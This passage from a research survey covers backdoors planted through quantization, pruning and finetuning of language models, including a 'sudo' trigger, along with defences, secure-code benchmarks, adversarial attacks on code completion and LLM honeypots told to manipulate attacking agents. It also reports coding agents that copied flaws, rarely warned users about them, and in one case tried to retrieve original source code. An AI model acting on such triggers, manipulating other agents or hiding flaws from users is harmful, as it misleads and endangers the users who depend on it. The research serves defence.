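The most direct precaution is to test a model again after processing it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps of finetuning, so users could catch it early. However, users will find only the behaviour they test for. In one version of the attack, the finetuned model advertised in up to 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained the word "sudo" and in at most 0.4% when it did not.

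Users can also check for the finetuning attack before they finetune. Quantizing an altered Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits raised its rate of advertising from 0.3% to 91.8%, though quantizing it to 8 bits revealed nothing. Adding enough random noise to its weights instead raised the rate to 99.1%.

Adding noise to a model's weights before quantization can remove the harmful behaviour planted by a quantization attack, because it pushes the weights out of their carefully chosen ranges. In the 2024 experiments, the right amount of noise raised the quantized Phi-2's rate of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% and barely affected its other abilities. A tenth as much noise raised the rate only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's ability to code. The right amount varies between models. Egashira and colleagues found it by testing several levels against an attack they had built themselves, which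 an ordinary user cannot do.

Defences against pruning attacks had mixed results. Some pruning methods use sample text to decide which weights matter. When Egashira and colleagues used examples of refused harmful requests as this sample text, compliance with harmful requests after SparseGPT pruning fell below 4% in all three models, but scores on general benchmarks dropped by three to four points. The same change had almost no effect with Wanda. Finetuning the pruned model on a mixture that included such refusals brought compliance close to zero in five steps, but the user would need to know what kind of harm to correct.

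Other groups have since developed stronger attacks and defences. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes training that widens the gap between the probabilities of harmful and harmless answers. In *ReQOR* (2026), Seo, Park and Park tested defences against this attack and the original one from 2024. Their own defence, ReQOR, uses the full-precision model as a reference because that version behaves well. It runs ordinary text through matching parts of the full-precision and quantized models, finds the main differences between their outputs, and adds a correction to the quantized model.

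The table shows how many harmful requests the quantized Qwen2.5-3B answered. Of the rival defences, QuantGuard changes how individual weights round, and FlipGuard alters the weights with the largest rounding errors. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with no defence.

| Defence | 2024 attack | Contrastive attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 88.2% | – |
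| Weaker noise | 0% | 33.1% | +1.1 points |
| Stronger noise | 0% | 0.2% | −0.5 points |
| FlipGuard | 0% | 22.7% | −2.9 points |
| QuantGuard | 0% | 0.2% | +0.4 points |
| ReQOR | 0% | 0% | +3.0 points |

All of these defences stop the 2024 attack on this model, and noise also works surprisingly well against the newer one. But results on one model may not hold for others. On Gemma-2-2B, QuantGuard left compliance at 63% under the contrastive attack. Seo and colleagues report that existing defences largely failed against the outlier attack from *Widening the Gap*, while ReQOR still greatly reduced its success. A compact version of ReQOR needs only about 3% more memory, but users need the full-precision model to apply it and cannot rely on a ready-made compressed file alone.

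Research on these attacks can also help attackers. Vero's group published code for the GGUF, pruning and finetuning attacks, but the licence for the finetuning code allows only research use. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a later paper on backdoors in distilled models, comes with code but no poisoned weights, to avoid helping attackers.

Sites that host models could protect many users at once by testing how each model behaves after quantization. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024 and wrote that such checks were "entirely absent" from popular platforms such as Hugging Face, though that may no longer be true. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents another quantization attack, also calls for integrity checks when people quantize models. A host would have to test several common formats, because a model can look harmless at 8 bits and misbehave at 4.

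## Tests of model-written code and of simulated servers

Language models write code with security flaws even when nobody has tampered with them. Since 2024 Vero has helped measure how often this happens and train models to avoid it.

### BaxBench

By early 2025 the standard tests of model-written code had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than 92% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Harder tests such as SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, also depended on how well a model searched files and used tools, and neither kind of test measured security.

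*BaxBench* (2025), by Vero and seven co-authors, requires models to write complete backends, the programs that run on a server and answer requests from browsers and apps. Backends are a demanding test of security because anyone on the internet may be able to send them hostile input. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, each with a description of the server and a formal list of the requests it must accept. Models implement each scenario in 14 frameworks (ready-made code for building servers) across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

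The testers run each finished program in an isolated container and send it two kinds of requests. Functional tests check that it answers normal requests correctly. Exploits, which security experts wrote in advance, attempt attacks such as reading a file outside the permitted folder or slipping a command into a database query. A program is "correct" if it passes all the functional tests, and "correct and secure" if every exploit also fails. The same tests work for every programming language because they interact with the program only from outside.

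One scenario, a calculator, shows how a program can pass the first test and fail the second. The server receives an expression such as "2+3" and returns the answer. The easiest solution is to hand the expression to the programming language's own evaluation function, which calculates every answer correctly. But that function may run any code it receives, so an attacker can send a command instead of a sum.

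The original experiments tested 11 models. The best, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

Scores have risen since then. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct programs for 81% of the tasks and programs that were also secure for 60%. They left out attacks that try to exhaust the server's resources, because those exploits often penalized programs for limits the specification never mentioned. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the originals.

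A smaller test from October 2026 gave similar results. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* describes three runs of the 28 scenarios, each in a single Python framework. When the prompt did not mention security, the runs produced 17, 16 and 18 programs that were both correct and secure. In the first run, a reminder written to match the exploits raised the number from 17 to 23, but a real developer would not know which attacks to list.

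Other tests give very different figures. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study that tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks from two other benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for the study.

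Veracode, another security company, tested 18 models in October 2026 and found an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56%, according to Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. A security score depends heavily on which flaws are tested. Nearly all the improvement was in log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. The pass rate for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in other visitors' browsers, rose only from 15% to 18%.

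### Generating new tests automatically

Writing a BaxBench scenario by hand takes about three hours. The benchmark also becomes less useful over time, because models improve and published tasks can end up in their training data. AutoBaxBuilder uses language models to write new scenarios, functional tests and exploits.

For each scenario in the main experiments, GPT-5 invented a server and wrote its specification, four models wrote sample programs for it, and GPT-5 then wrote the functional tests. When a sample program failed a test, either the program or the test could be wrong. GPT-5 first repaired the programs using only their error logs, without seeing the test code, so that it could not tailor them to a faulty test. It then compared the tests and programs with the specification and corrected whichever seemed to be at fault. The system discarded any scenario for which no program passed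 all the tests.

The exploits had to pass a stricter check. GPT-5 ran each one against a sample program and judged whether the result was right. It then made a second version of the program, removing the flaw if the first had it and adding it if not. It worked from a description of the flaw, again without seeing the exploit. The system accepted an exploit only if it succeeded against the vulnerable version and failed against the safe one.

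A scenario took about two hours of computing and cost $3.90 on average. A person needed about 15 minutes to check it, a twelfth of the time it takes to write one by hand.

To validate the method, von Arx and colleagues generated new tests for the 28 original scenarios and ran both the new and the hand-made tests on the same programs. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result on 80.9% of the programs and the same ranking of the models. Some disagreements came from two wrong tests and two ambiguous specifications in the hand-made set.

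Compared with the original exploits, the new ones flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure. Most of these programs probably had real flaws that the original exploits had missed, since a manual check of all 71 new exploits found only one unsound. But the new exploits missed 164 insecure programs that the original ones had caught, mostly because they did not test for passwords stored as plain text. A program that withstands every prepared exploit may still be insecure, so all these security scores are upper limits.

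One flaw can also hide another. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which Vero co-authored, describes a server on which the test for poorly protected passwords did not trigger because missing access controls had already exposed the data.

Von Arx and colleagues then generated 40 new scenarios, called AutoBaxBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the best scores:

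| Scenarios | Number | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 28 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 20 | 84% | 40% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 10 | 83% | 25% |

The server must handle one kind of request at the easiest level, about three at the middle level, and about five at the hardest. Correctness was almost the same at every level, and security fell clearly only at the hardest.

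The drop from 60% on BaxBench does not show that Claude had memorized the older tasks. The new exploits are stricter and also lowered scores on the old scenarios, and nobody has published model solutions to BaxBench.

Because GPT-5 wrote the tasks, they might have favoured it, so von Arx and colleagues built another 40 scenarios with different models. Models ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation above 0.9, and the researchers found no systematic advantage for the models used to build a set.

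New tasks prevent contamination only until someone publishes them, and AutoBaxBench is now public. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, keeps some of its tasks secret. The scores of eleven coding agents on its public and secret tasks differed by an average of 2.7 points. Contamination therefore seems to have had little effect on this benchmark so far, although the two sets may also differ slightly in difficulty.

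### Training models to write safer code

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, by Jingxuan He, Vero and colleagues, predates BaxBench. It introduces SafeCoder, a method that adds security examples to instruction tuning, the finetuning that teaches a model to follow requests. An automated pipeline collects the examples from public code repositories. Each example pairs vulnerable code with its repaired version, and the model learns to prefer the repair.

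They tested SafeCoder on six models in 60 scenarios. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that the trained models wrote secure code about 90% of the time, roughly 30% more than the same models tuned without the security examples. Their scores on general tests of coding and knowledge stayed about the same.

The security and coding scores came from separate tasks, so the 90% figure does not measure how many programs were both secure and correct. The study measured security with a static analyser, which scans code for known bad patterns. Such tools miss some flaws and report some that do not exist.

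Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The BaxBench experiments had shown that these models can avoid many security flaws when prompted to, but otherwise write insecure code about as often as other models. The instruction also tends to make them write fewer working programs. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced a newer method, *SecPI*, which trains reasoning models to think about security without being prompted to.

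They began with a general collection of programming problems and had a small OpenAI model pick out those where a security flaw was possible. This left 1,327 problems covering 78 types of flaw. They gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, detailed instructions to solve each problem by listing the likely flaws, drafting the code, and revising it to remove them. They then trained other models on R1's reasoning and code but left out the instructions, so that the models would learn to follow these steps by default. Building the dataset and training a model with 32 billion weights cost less than $100.

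QwQ 32B, the best of the four models the researchers trained, improved from 48.2% to 62.2% correct and secure solutions on CWEval, a benchmark of single functions. On BaxBench, it improved only from about 18% to 22%. The 18% is its score after a first round of training on the BaxBench format, which the researchers had to add because the original models wrote so few working servers.

On BaxBench, SecPI raised the share of correct programs that were also secure by an average of 23.3 percentage points across the four models. The share of all programs that were both correct and secure rose by only 2.3 points, and most attempts still did not produce a working server.

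The effect on ordinary programming problems ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 2. By comparison, adding security instructions to the prompt lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by 4.1 points and that of its o3 by 6.2.

SecPI also beat PurpCode, an earlier model trained for secure coding, which scored 30.9% on CWEval. PurpCode used 78,000 training examples, but it started from a model without reasoning, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. All four models in the SecPI study were much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may have less to gain from the same training.

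### How nearby text affects new code

An attacker can also make code completion tools write less secure code by adding a short piece of text to their input. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) showed that this can raise the rate of insecure code by more than 50% while the code still works. The attack does not require access to the model's weights, and it worked on commercial services, including GitHub Copilot.

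Sun and colleagues found a similar effect with no attacker involved. They tested five coding agents, which explore a project and edit its files on their own, on 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. The agents included ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

Every agent copied flaws from the surrounding code. The share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the nearby code was insecure than when it was secure. The share fell most for the agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, from 91% to 42%. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

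The effect was much smaller on 96 tasks adapted from AutoBaxBench, where the agent wrote a new server next to several unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring servers, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. An agent can ignore a neighbouring server, but it has to read the surrounding code to complete part of an existing program.

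In the C and C++ tasks, the researchers counted code as working if it compiled and as secure if it did not crash on a single input known to crash the original program. The projects are public, so the agents may have seen the original code in training. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs but had no network access.

Most of these benchmarks leave out the review that code may get before it goes into use. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. An automatic review step could therefore catch many mistakes, but the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the result does not show how often an agent would report a flaw that isn't there.

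Without that question, the agents rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three never did. Sun and colleagues say that developers are checking a shrinking share of the agents' output, which makes the missing warnings matter more. They cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day.

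### Honeyval

Honeyval uses BaxBench servers to test how well language models can act as honeypots, a defence that is useful only while an attacker keeps interacting with it. Simple honeypots send fixed replies, which attackers soon recognize. More realistic ones run real software, which an attacker might take over. A language model can make up believable replies with no real system behind them.

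Vero and colleagues had models imitate servers based on 16 specifications from BaxBench. AI agents attacked these simulated servers, each with a specific goal, such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password. The goals were impossible because the database did not exist. The researchers counted the attacker's requests, compared the running costs of the two sides, and recorded how often the attacker identified the server as a honeypot.

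They also ran two control tests with the same settings. The first checked that the agents were capable attackers by having them attack real versions of the servers. The agents broke into 59% to 99% of the vulnerable ones. The second used BaxBench's functional tests to measure how faithfully the honeypots imitated a server.

Honeypots run by the five inexpensive models tested kept attackers busy for an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for honeypots with fixed rules. The agents recognized the model-based honeypots 24% of the time on average and the rule-based ones far more often. Google's Gemini CLI recognized more of the model-based honeypots than the other agents did, but also mistook many real servers for honeypots.

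The attacking agents cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots on average. Even the fastest of the five models running the honeypots took more than three seconds to reply, and the agents sometimes cited delays as evidence of a honeypot. A different kind of model, DiffusionGemma, replied in 0.6 seconds. Reusing stored replies cut this to 0.2 seconds but raised the detection rate from 50% to 79%.

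The researchers also gave the five models extra instructions:

| Instruction to the honeypot | Requests per attack | Detected | Functional tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the server | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also try to manipulate attacking agents | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |
| Also convince attackers that the server is secure | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |

Attempts to manipulate the agents mostly failed and revealed the honeypot. The models also tried to manipulate the harmless functional tests, so a real deployment could send strange replies to ordinary visitors.

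Vero and colleagues treat longer interactions as a sign that a defender can learn more, but this measure is rough. One version of DiffusionGemma, which left earlier requests out of the model's input when they seemed irrelevant, drew 130 requests per attack, the most of any setup in that comparison. But it passed only 28% of the functional tests, and attackers detected it 82% of the time. Agents may have sent some of the 130 requests to make sense of inconsistent replies.

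The attackers had the full server specification and knew they might be facing a honeypot. Human experts might behave differently, and the experiments did not cover automated attacks that scan many servers at once.
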